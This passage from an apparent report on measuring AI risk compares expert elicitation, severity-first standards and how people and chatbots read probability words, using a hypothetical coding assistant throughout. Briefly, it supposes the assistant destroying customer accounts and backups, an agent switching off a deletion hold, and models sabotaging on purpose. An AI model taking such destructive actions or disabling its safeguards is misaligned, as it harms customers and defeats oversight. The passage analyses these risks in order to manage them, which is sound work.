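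Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the step-by-step method to nine cyberattack scenarios. They approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made 50 estimates for one scenario, which was so demanding that the experts covered only that scenario. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts.

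The experts varied greatly in how they expressed uncertainty. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide interval, but the correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their interval ranged from 0.08 (almost no relationship) to 0.8. This correlation doesn't measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was a third of the starting value for attacks without AI, perhaps because the expert had overlooked that value.

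For the scenario that both the human experts and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. After the simulation combined all the factors, their estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they can at least use the breakdown to see where the disagreement comes from.

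Agreement among language models would not show that their estimates are accurate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that models' estimates of that risk average 10.2%, while human experts' estimates do not converge. Models trained on much the same text may be repeating the same guesses.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a much larger group of 272 AI experts in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks, including cyberattacks, false information and AI systems pursuing unintended goals. Experts estimated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 respondents.

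For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as usual, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to about 12% when the experts assumed precautions. The 95% confidence interval around the 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It measures uncertainty about the panel's average, not how much the experts disagreed or where the true probability lies.

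The experts disagreed most about the extremes. Their typical estimates of expected harm clustered around the middle level, "substantial", but their probabilities of catastrophe varied sharply. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment, than about some with precedents, such as cybercrime.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the panellists are AI risk specialists, not forecasters with a proven record. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be unusually worried. The researchers say the averages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, meaning nobody has shown that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

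They also warn against combining the 18 probabilities. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. But the same failure could cause several of these catastrophes, and the survey did not collect estimates of the joint probability.

### How well the numbers have scored

There is little evidence on how accurate experts' probabilities about AI have been. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) did, but this difference doesn't establish which group is right. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but one tournament set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the Delphi study's.

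Scoring a probability is simple once the outcome is known. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because an event with a true probability of 10% usually doesn't happen. The Delphi forecasts run to 2030, and even then 24 related outcomes will be a small sample.

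Murray and colleagues want to register predictions before experiments that compare people working with and without AI help, which would give results sooner. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still lists elicitation, validation and updating among the field's open questions. The forecasts that OpenAI checked against real traffic have a better record, but they came from measurement rather than expert judgement.

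The coding company's three engineers guessed that the assistant wrongly deletes files in 0.2% to 0.8% of tasks on servers whose logs the company can't see. The company could start scoring their judgement now by asking them to guess the rates of 20 faults in a product whose logs it can see, then counting the faults. If an engineer's guesses were usually three times too low, the company would have good reason to raise that engineer's estimate for deletions, though accuracy on common faults doesn't guarantee accuracy on rare ones.

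### False precision and anchoring

Critics object that a number such as 0.1% looks more exact than the judgement behind it, and that people who see it shift their own estimates towards it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, known as anchoring. The experts who reviewed their starting values saw a finished model and might have given different figures if they had built it themselves.

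In a small experiment, Murray, Barrett and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons for them, and warned the reviewing expert that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three, but suggested about 60% for one step where the original estimate was 50% and the false one was 85%. That may have been an independent opinion, or the false number may have raised it. One expert and three false values are too few to tell. Ordinary readers also wouldn't be warned that some values might be false.

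The reply to the charge of false precision is that an interval shows how unsure the experts are. The coding company can see this from "between 0.03% and 0.33%" but not from "low". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that simulation makes the remaining uncertainty explicit and open to audit. This is a good argument for publishing intervals but a weak defence of a single number, and it doesn't help if the interval is too narrow or if people quote only the middle. Murray and colleagues also say that their intervals probably understate the total risk when rare, extreme events cause much of the harm.

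Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, accept that precise numbers aren't always feasible or appropriate. When analysts do use them, the paper recommends calibrating the experts, reporting uncertainty and accounting for dependence between steps.

### Numbers in company safety policies

A numerical estimate is more useful if the AI company has said how much risk it will accept. American aviation regulators, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, looked for similar limits in 12 AI companies' safety policies and found none that gave both a probability and a severity of harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries,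 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not give an acceptable probability for it.

The review marked the policies on 65 criteria, and total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate. None set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them succeed. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's policy gave a doubling as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" AI research, but the next version kept the phrase and dropped the example.

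The scores cover companies' written policies rather than their practices, and the reviewers took their standard from industries with decades more experience. The reviewers work or worked at SaferAI, the organisation behind the quantitative method described above, so they could be expected to value numbers. SaferAI also helped to write the policy of G42, which came third. Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment period had closed, so the scores don't reflect it. These limitations don't affect the finding that the policies lacked numerical risk limits, which anyone can check by reading them.

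A company that sets a limit also has to decide how sure it must be that the risk is below that limit. If the coding company accepts a 0.2% yearly chance of destroying a customer's database, its best guess of 0.1% is within the limit, but the top of its interval, 0.33%, is not. If the errors are unrelated, there is about a 17% chance that the true figure is above 0.2%. The company could release the assistant if it requires 80% confidence, but not if it requires 95%.

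## The case for deciding without a frequency estimate

The coding company's decision about the database depended on how far it trusted its experts' guesses. Some engineers, regulators and lawyers think no decision about grave harm should rest on guesses like these. If nobody can know the rate, they would set aside both frequency bands and numerical estimates and ask how bad the result could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what would prevent it if the system failed.

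### Medical devices and aircraft

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, took this approach in its 2005 guidance on software. It generally treats risk as severity multiplied by probability, but it advised manufacturers to judge software by the severity of a failure, "assuming that the failure will occur". It reasoned that they can't estimate the probability with traditional statistics. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for identical valves by counting failures, because the valves wear out at different times, but a bug is in every copy of a program from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it.

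This reasoning applies only partly to language models. Their answers to the same query vary, so a tester can estimate a failure rate for one query by repeating it, but cannot estimate the rate across everything people will ask.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical software, also says the probability of a software failure "shall be assumed to be 1", but now only for deciding which safety class the software belongs to. According to the Johner Institute, which advises device manufacturers, the 2006 edition told them to put the probability of a hazardous malfunction at 100%. The 2015 amendment removed that passage.

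The amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), defines three classes by the worst harm the software could contribute to. Software belongs in class C if it could contribute to death or serious injury, and in class B if it could contribute only to lesser injuries. It belongs in class A if it can't contribute to a hazard, or if safeguards outside the software keep the risk acceptable. Manufacturers must test the software system in every class, verify its units in classes B and C, and document a detailed design for each unit in class C. They can lower the class by adding an outside safeguard, such as a hardware valve that limits the dose from a pump, but not by arguing that the software rarely fails.

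The next edition may relax this. *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, by Kaestner and Furlong, describes a draft that Kaestner is helping to write. Under the draft, manufacturers would still assume their software contains defects, but could argue that a defect is unlikely to cause a failure. If they couldn't quantify that likelihood, they would have to use the highest level. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the new edition might not appear until 2029, so the 2015 wording still applies.

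The aircraft software standard DO-178C similarly assigns software one of five levels based on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The level determines how thoroughly developers must check the software, but it doesn't represent a failure rate. Regulators do want a rate for the equipment as a whole, so engineers have to defend figures such as one failure in a billion hours.

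### Ladkin's case against ultra-low claims

*Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) argues that developers should give up such figures because they can't support them. Good programmers leave a little under one defect in every thousand lines of code, and the best result Ladkin knew of was one in 25,000. Testing can't support the figures either, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. Ladkin also cites Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's result that developers can't use testing to become confident that a program fails less than once in a million hours unless they were about that confident before testing.

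According to Ladkin, even the best statistical testing finds only the faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours. Many failures come from rarer faults. Edward Adams studied the errors that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. A third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or about 44 million hours.

Ladkin argues against developers citing their methods in place of their tests, because nobody has shown a reliable link between following a development process and the quality of the product. Mathematical methods eliminate whole classes of error, and Ladkin has no technical objection to them, but they can't establish a rate of one in a billion either.

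This is a strong argument against claiming an ultra-low rate, but it doesn't show that the true rate is high. Many defects rarely cause failures. The Johner Institute cites estimates that Windows XP had more than a million defects and still ran for an average of 300 hours between failures. Ladkin also doesn't explain how a regulator should decide once the developer drops the claim. Classifying software by severity at least gives the regulator a way to decide how much checking to require.

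### Starting from a likelihood of 1

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) apply the assumption of failure to AI benchmarks, the standard tests people use to compare models. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, covers 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it. BenchRisk scores benchmarks rather than AI systems, but an assessor could use the same arithmetic for AI systems.

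Each of these failure modes has a severity between 0 and 1, and its likelihood starts at 1. The benchmark's makers can reduce either number by adopting mitigations from a list of 196. For example, a benchmark becomes less useful if developers can run it as often as they like, because they can tune their models to it. BenchRisk gives this a severity of 0.8, so the risk also starts at 0.8. AILuminate's makers restrict access, which cuts the likelihood by 70%, to 0.3. The remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and AILuminate scores the difference, 0.56 points. WinoGrande doesn't restrict access, so it scores nothing here, and its makers couldn't change that by arguing that such tuning is rare.

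The 70% is an expert's judgement, so BenchRisk still depends on estimates of likelihood. It also multiplies the effects of mitigations, so two that each halve the likelihood reduce it to a quarter of its original value. That is too optimistic if both tend to fail in the same circumstances, as redundant versions of a program often do.

It can also be unclear whether a mitigation is in place. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark from public information, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. McGregor and colleagues plan to let benchmark makers score their own benchmarks without having to provide evidence. This should correct some mistakes by outsiders, but an assessor using the method on a dangerous AI system would need to inspect the safeguards.

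### Severity first in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but doesn't explain how to combine them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare several interpretations. The most straightforward is expected harm. An assessor multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results, but an extreme harm can then count as a minimal risk if its probability is low enough. A regulator could instead judge severity first, and might then estimate probabilities only for systems above some threshold.

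Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach. It bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, and the ban doesn't depend on how often the technology would harm someone. The Act's list of high-risk uses also starts from severity. Probability is considered later, since a provider can have a listed system treated as lower risk if it poses no significant risk in practice.

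This is the researchers' interpretation, because the European Commission hasn't published a method for calculating risk. They still want regulators to consider frequency, and would combine severity-first classification with a balancing exercise that includes expected harm, the benefits of the system's purpose and the costs of regulation.

### A rare, irreversible action

Suppose customers let the coding assistant manage their cloud accounts. It could permanently delete an account and all its backups, which would cost the customer $5 million. It never did this in 100,000 test sessions, and the company's engineers guess that it would happen once in 10 million sessions. Customers will run a million sessions a year.

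The company could have the cloud service wait seven days before deleting any backup. Assume that this would prevent every such loss, and that the delays and extra storage would cost $2 million a year. The assistant also breaks a working test in one session in ten, and each repair costs $15 of a programmer's time.

| | Deleting an account and its backups | Breaking a test |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per session | 1 in 10 million (guess) | 1 in 10 (measured) |
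| Cost each time | $5 million | $15 |
| Expected cost per year | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Expected-harm rule | Second priority; the hold costs more than it saves | First priority |
| Severity-first rule | First priority; add the hold or withhold the permission | Second priority |

The two rules give different answers about the order of work and the hold, but the expected-harm result depends on the engineers' guess. The hold is worth its cost if the assistant deletes more than one account per 2.5 million sessions. By the rule of three, the tests rule out only rates above about 1 in 33,000. To show that the rate is below the break-even point, the company would need 7.5 million clean test sessions, which would cost $75 million at $10 each.

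An assessor who uses expected harm should also allow for the chance that the guess is wrong. Suppose the assessor thinks, after seeing the tests, that there is a 5% chance the true rate is 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is then about $3 million a year, which is more than either the hold or the broken tests cost, so the two rules now lead to the same decision.

They would still disagree if the company had excellent evidence for 1 in 10 million. Under a strict severity-first rule, the company would spend $2 million a year to prevent an average loss of $500,000. Someone could defend that if the loss would bankrupt the customer, but then $5 million was too low a figure for the harm. Gasiola and colleagues' interpretation would let the company consider the low probability at the second step. Severity-first rules are therefore most useful when evidence about the rate is poor.

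### Choosing a convenient probability

Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies may engage in "risk hacking", choosing the definition of probability that suits them. For the account deletions, the company could report the observed rate of zero or the engineers' guess of 1 in 10 million per session. It could restate that guess as about a 10% chance of at least one loss in the year. It could also report the upper limit from the tests, which allows for 30 losses a year.

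A company that reports only the observed rate has a reason to test less, because running fewer sessions makes it more likely to see no deletions. This matters under the AI Act because providers carry out many of the assessments themselves. The researchers recommend requiring estimates under several definitions, which would make it harder to publish only the most reassuring one.

Putting severity first removes some of this freedom, but companies can understate severity too. The coding company might describe the worst case as a temporary loss of access, arguing that customers usually keep another copy. Gasiola and colleagues acknowledge that severity is hard to measure, especially for harms such as a loss of privacy, and that it can depend on whose point of view the assessor takes.

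### Priorities and useful systems

If assessors treat every failure as certain, they can't use likelihood to decide what to fix first. They can rank failures by severity, but that doesn't separate failures that are equally bad, and an agent with broad permissions may have dozens of ways to cause an irreversible loss. Assessors could start with the failures that have no safeguard, as BenchRisk's arithmetic would suggest, or estimate likelihood only within the most severe group, where even a rough estimate could help rank the failures.

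Neither answer helps with harms that are small but widespread. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each slightly affect a user's mental health. If an assessor judges the severity of each post separately, none will seem serious. To judge the total harm instead, the assessor needs to know how often posts do harm.

Assuming the worst can also make a useful product look unacceptable. In the Johner Institute's example, a manufacturer that assumes its medication display software is certain to fail must also assume that it will almost always show the wrong drug. A nurse may notice the mistake or the patient may tolerate it, but the remaining risk will usually be too high. Software that runs on its own may also have no outside safeguard. The institute argues that manufacturers should estimate a realistic probability instead, and suggests that they can assume at most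 one failure in 100 uses for new software that is carefully developed and tested.

Georg Heidenreich, who worked on the standard, replies in the same article that the 100% assumption was only for choosing the safety class. A high class requires more design and testing but does not ban the software. This is a good answer for medical software, because the manufacturer can do the extra work and then sell the product. It helps less with an AI agent if nobody knows what extra work would make a harmful action sufficiently unlikely. The company may then have to withhold a permission from the agent, and customers lose whatever the agent would have done with it.

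### Likelihood in the choice of scenarios

Assessors can't consider every conceivable failure, so they have to decide which are credible, and that is already a judgement about likelihood. In its 2005 guidance, the FDA told manufacturers to consider the worst "reasonably foreseeable" consequences. In the 2023 replacement, it asks for fuller documentation if a failure could create a "probable" risk of death or serious injury, and explains that "probable" excludes purely hypothetical risks. The Johner Institute finds the same problem in a withdrawn draft of IEC 62304, where deciding whether a situation "can" lead to unacceptable risk partly meant judging its probability.

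For an AI system, judging which failures are possible may matter more than any later step. An assessor who dismisses deliberate sabotage by a model as hypothetical has in effect given it a probability of zero without having to defend that number. Supporters of the severity-first approach can answer that it is easier to judge whether a failure is possible than whether it happens once in a million sessions or once in a billion. That is often true, but assessors should still list the scenarios they excluded and why, so that others can object.

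Assessors also need to know how likely the safeguards are to fail, which is often easier to find out than the model's behaviour rate. The coding company can't run 7.5 million agent sessions, but it can order thousands of deletions on dummy accounts and check that the cloud service waits seven days each time. It would also have to have people and models try to get around the hold, because an agent with access to the account settings might switch it off.

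## Do readers understand frequency words as they were meant?

A frequency band is useful only if readers understand roughly what range the assessor meant. Kent's colleagues agreed to the phrase "a serious possibility" and then put very different odds on it. Psychologists have since studied this kind of misunderstanding in experiments where thousands of people read climate reports, intelligence reports and drug leaflets. The words and formats are much the same as those used for an AI system's behaviour, though the experiments didn't test labels for that purpose.

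### Words without numbers

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, had 223 people in Illinois read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants used a slider to mark the probability they thought the IPCC authors meant, then the lowest and highest values they thought those authors could have meant. Some participants saw only the sentences, while others could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time.

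A quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%, although the IPCC defines it as over 90%. Among participants who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The wording may have caused some of this confusion, because the researchers had rewritten four sentences to use negative terms, which produced some awkward double negatives. But only one of the three "very unlikely" sentences was among those four, and readings of the same term didn't differ systematically between sentences.

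The pattern also appears far outside Illinois. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a later survey with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than intended.

People read frequency words for side effects as far higher risks than the EU's definitions allow. *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002) reported four studies in which more than 750 people estimated the chance of a side effect from either words or numbers, and found that the words led people to grossly overestimate the risk. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. On average, they read "common" as 34.2% and "rare" as 18.0%. The EU's upper limits are 10% and 0.1%, so the average reading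 of "rare" was 180 times the highest rate the word should cover. A few very high answers can pull up an average when the right answer is so close to zero, so the typical patient may have been less far off.

*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomised trials by Berry, Knapp and their colleagues in Britain. Participants read short leaflets that differed only in whether they gave the frequency of side effects in words or in numbers. Compared with numbers, words raised the average estimate by about 32 percentage points for "very common", 35 for "common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare". The difference for "rare" is a hundred times the EU's upper limit for that word. Nearly all the trials used imaginary prescriptions, so they show how people read leaflets for medicines they will not be taking.

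*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of laypeople. The average percentage people took "rare" to mean ranged from 7% to 21% depending on the study, and for "common" it ranged from 34% to 71%.

Choosing a different word probably wouldn't help. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in general practice in which participants gave "rarely" and "almost never" the lowest numbers of all the terms tested, but those numbers still averaged 7.5% and 9.9%. Ordinary English may have no word that most people take to mean one in a thousand. This is a serious problem for AI assessors, because many of the rates they care about are even lower.

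### Severity and context

People also attach different numbers to the same word depending on what it describes. British readers of drug leaflets gave higher estimates for mild side effects than for severe ones when the leaflet called both "common" or both "rare". This makes some sense, since people already believe that headaches happen more often than organ failure and probably combine that belief with the word. But the EU defines each word the same way for mild and severe side effects.

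In the Illinois experiment, participants gave "likely" a higher probability when it described the most extreme hot and cold days than when it described a 4-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suspect this is because "most extreme" is vague, but note that severity could also have contributed. A vague definition of "overselling" or "deception" might have a similar effect on readers of an AI safety report.

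People seem to agree less on what negative words mean. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, found that people's best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". They suggest that people get less practice with unlikely events because events that happen are more noticeable than events that don't. They also cite research in which weather forecasters trained to associate particular numbers with particular phrases varied as much as anyone else when the context changed.

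Suppose the coding company labels both needless confirmation requests and wrongly deleted files "rare", meaning that each happens in less than 0.1% of tasks. If customers read these labels the way patients read leaflets, they will overestimate both rates and think the requests are more common than the deletions, although the company meant that both rates fall in the same band.

### Printing the limits beside the word

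In the experiments, printing a word's numerical range in the same sentence helped readers understand the word as intended, sometimes a lot. Putting the range elsewhere helped very little.

Wintle and colleagues tested this with 924 people, about half of them in Australia. They read eight statements from American intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate for each. One group saw only the words, one could click through to a table of definitions, one could hover over the word to see its range, and one saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

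Each answer's score was the overlap between the reader's range and the official one, divided by the total length the two covered. Someone who reads "very unlikely" as 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, shares 10 points out of the 19 covered and scores 53%. The average score was 32% for words alone, 39% with the table, 40% with hovering and 66% with brackets. The table and hovering did poorly partly because fewer than half of the people who had them ever used them. Those who did scored 44% and 49%, still well below the brackets group.

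This way of scoring is a little harsh, because an answer of 10–15% lies entirely inside the official range but scores only 33%. Counting how many best estimates fall inside the range is simpler, and most of the figures below do that.

| Experiment | Measure | No range beside the word | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, Illinois | Best estimates inside the range | 47% | 59% |
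| Another climate survey by Budescu's team | Best estimates inside the range | 21% | 30% |
| Worldwide climate survey | Average consistency with the IPCC | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues | Best estimates inside the range | 59% | 82% |
| Wintle and colleagues | Average overlap of ranges | 32% | 66% |

In the best case, nearly one in five estimates fell outside the range printed in the same sentence. In two of the climate surveys, more than half did. The Illinois participants' median reading of "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17% when they saw the numbers, which is still above the IPCC's limit of 10%.

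The results for intelligence reports are probably better because the bands on the American scale, unlike the IPCC's, don't overlap, and because its "very unlikely" runs up to 20%, so a reading skewed towards 50% can still fall within the band. Wintle and colleagues cite another experiment in which people's readings were less skewed towards 50% when the text gave both ends of the range, such as "0–33%", than when it gave only "less than 33%". An AI company could easily do the same by writing "0–0.1% of tasks".

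In the drug trials, people who saw only numbers still overestimated the risk, and only 9% to 50% of them, depending on the trial, gave the right figure. Statin patients who saw a number instead of "rare" estimated the risk at 2.1% on average, which is far better than the 18.0% estimated by those who saw the word, but still at least 21 times too high. Büchter and colleagues suggest that low numeracy may be one reason, and that patients may think their own risk is above average. A customer who considers their own projects unusually messy could likewise reasonably expect a higher rate than the one an AI company reports.

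If readers can use the numbers, adding a frequency word may do harm. The EU now recommends printing both, but one trial in Büchter and colleagues' review suggests that adding the word weakens the number's effect on how likely people think a side effect is. The result comes from an unplanned analysis, so it is weak evidence. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* also describes an experiment with 134 people in which a single frequency worked better than a band for two of four side effects of the cancer drug tamoxifen. This favours publishing an estimated rate when there is one, and a band only when there isn't.

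Another option is to change the limits to match how people already use the words. Budescu reports that limits fitted to Americans' everyday usage agreed with about 40% of British and Australian readings of the IPCC sentences, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own limits. This could work for a scale that covers 0% to 100%, but it would fail for most AI behaviours because it would put "rare" at around 10% and leave no word for one in a thousand or one in a million.

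Andreadis and colleagues found that most people preferred numbers, alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 samples where researchers had asked, even though writers often say that readers dislike numbers or that numbers look falsely scientific. Analysts can also get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put figures such as "1/10" beside its likelihood words between 2004 and 2011. Its members resisted the practice at first but came to accept it.

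### Reading a risk matrix

Readers of a risk matrix also have to remember how far apart the bands are. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments on this with 2,699 people in Britain. They used the likelihood bands from the UK's National Risk Register and imaginary flood risks. The main test had 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two flood defences had reduced a likelihood more.

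In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a short text about risks or one of three risk matrices. Average scores for the four formats were between 7.2 and 7.8 out of 18. Only the matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner led to significantly higher scores than the text, and the difference was small.

Changing the labels had a much bigger effect. In the second experiment, half of the 1,273 people saw the levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the rest saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. Both groups were told that each level was five times the last. People with the ordinary labels averaged 7.61, and people with the geometric ones averaged 10.39.

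Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which the geometric group could work out directly from the labels. When Sutherland and colleagues left out these questions, the geometric group's advantage shrank only slightly. That group did a little worse on easy questions that only required reading a value off the chart, perhaps because the labels were unfamiliar.

This is encouraging for anyone who uses decade bands, which could be labelled 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. But the researchers didn't test tenfold steps, and even with the better labels they did test, people got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong. The UK government's 2026 guide still scores likelihood from 1 to 5.

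### When a model writes or reads the word

Language models now draft many of the documents that contain these words, and summarise them for readers. A model may therefore interpret the word for a band before a person does.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to rate each of 11 probability terms ten times with a whole number from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the terms in the same order as people did, and their numbers were similar for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most other terms, the models gave higher numbers. "Possible", the word Kent wanted to reserve for odds nobody could estimate, averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

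The probabilities people assign to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while those that models assign add up to about 96%. A person who reads "unlikely" in a model's answer will therefore tend to assume a lower probability than the model would assign to it. The gap may be larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the evidence for this is weak.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a word that fitted, and then asked separately what number that word meant. On average, the two numbers differed by 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. A model that always answered 50 would be off by an average of 25.

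Some of this error is unavoidable, because a model with few words has to use each one for many numbers. If it divides a 100-point scale into *k* equal parts and always returns the middle of the right part, its average error is a quarter of a part's width, or 25/*k* points. GPT-5.5 used 15 different values, so its minimum average error was 1.7 points, and most of its actual 4.5-point error came from inconsistency.

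The scale is the bigger limitation for AI behaviour rates. The models could answer only in whole numbers, so the test can't show whether they distinguish 0.4% from 0.04%. The experiments on people share this problem. The Illinois slider was 11.5 centimetres long, so 0.1% was about a tenth of a millimetre. The test also presented the terms to each model out of context and in a single wording, and the companies have since released newer models.

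A University of Southern California study of older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, was less reassuring. Ballon reports in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough* that the models' numbers differed significantly from people's for 13 of 17 phrases. People took "likely" to mean about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it closer to four-fifths. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since a statistically significant difference can be small, and both found that models give higher numbers for "likely" than people do. GPT-3.5 was closer to people than GPT-4 on several phrases, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily interpret these words more like people do.

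Context affects models too. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave a phrase a higher number when it described a statement they rated as true. The effect was much larger in models than in people. If this holds generally, a model that summarises a safety report could shift the meaning of "unlikely" towards its own estimate of the risk.

Medical frequency words are the closest to the terms an AI company would use for rates. Researchers at Vanderbilt Health put patients' questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the chatbots took "rare" to mean up to 4% of people, "uncommon" up to 12% and "common" up to 36%. These are 40, 12 and 3.6 times the EU's limits, so the relative error is again largest for the rarest category. The chatbots often gave no number, especially when the problem was severe or the patient sounded anxious.

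Even if a report prints the limits, they may not reach the reader. Suppose the coding company writes "wrongly deleted files: rare (0.01–0.1% of tasks)", and a customer asks a chatbot for a summary. The summary keeps the word "rare" but leaves out the range. The customer then asks what "rare" means, and the chatbot answers "up to 4%". With 10,000 tasks a year, the customer would expect up to 400 deletions when the company meant no more than 10. The Vanderbilt study didn't test this sequence, but each step is plausible. Mayank Kejriwal, who worked on the Southern California study, recommends that models ask what a vague term means, or at least show how they are interpreting it.

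### An experiment on AI labels

A fairly simple experiment could show whether these findings apply to AI safety reports. Researchers would recruit people who use such reports, such as engineers, buyers and regulators, along with ordinary users. Each person would read about one behaviour of a coding assistant in one of five formats:

- a bare word, such as "medium";
- the word with a link to a table of limits;
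- the word with its range and unit, such as "medium (0.1–1% of tasks)";
- the range and unit without the word;
- a single estimate, such as "about 4 in every 1,000 tasks".

The behaviour would be either trivial or severe, and its frequency band would range from above 1% to below 0.01%. Half of the participants would read the original line and the other half a chatbot's summary of it.

Participants would then type how many times they expect the behaviour in a million tasks. Typing a number avoids the slider's problem with small rates, and the researchers could score errors as ratios. Someone who reads 0.1% as 1% is off by less than a point on a percentage scale, but they expect 10,000 cases in a million tasks instead of 1,000.

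A harder question would test whether readers understood the unit of exposure. If a behaviour happens in 0.1–1% of tasks, how likely is a customer who runs 200 tasks to see it at least once? The correct answer is about 18% to 87%, but a reader who confuses the rate per task with the rate per customer will answer 0.1–1%.

The researchers would need about 475 people for each format to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of answers inside the band. Testing five formats, each in an original and a summarised version, would require roughly 4,750 people, less than half the number of responses in the worldwide climate survey.

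If at least nine in ten readers shown the word with its range gave answers inside the band, whether the behaviour was trivial or severe, companies could reasonably keep using anchored bands. If readers did better with the range alone, the companies should drop the word. If they did clearly best with the single estimate, that would support the people who want assessors to publish numbers. If most readers were wrong by a factor of ten even when shown the range, a decade band would convey almost nothing, however carefully the assessors had chosen it.

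## Do bands rank and add up risks correctly?

Even if every reader knew the limits of every band and every assessor chose the right band, decisions could still go wrong because of how people combine bands. They use a likelihood band and a severity band together to decide which of two problems is worse, and they conclude from a list of "low" ratings that the whole system is safe.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox compared risk matrix ratings with expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by severity. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. If severe hazards are mostly rare, choosing by the matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

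### A reversed ranking

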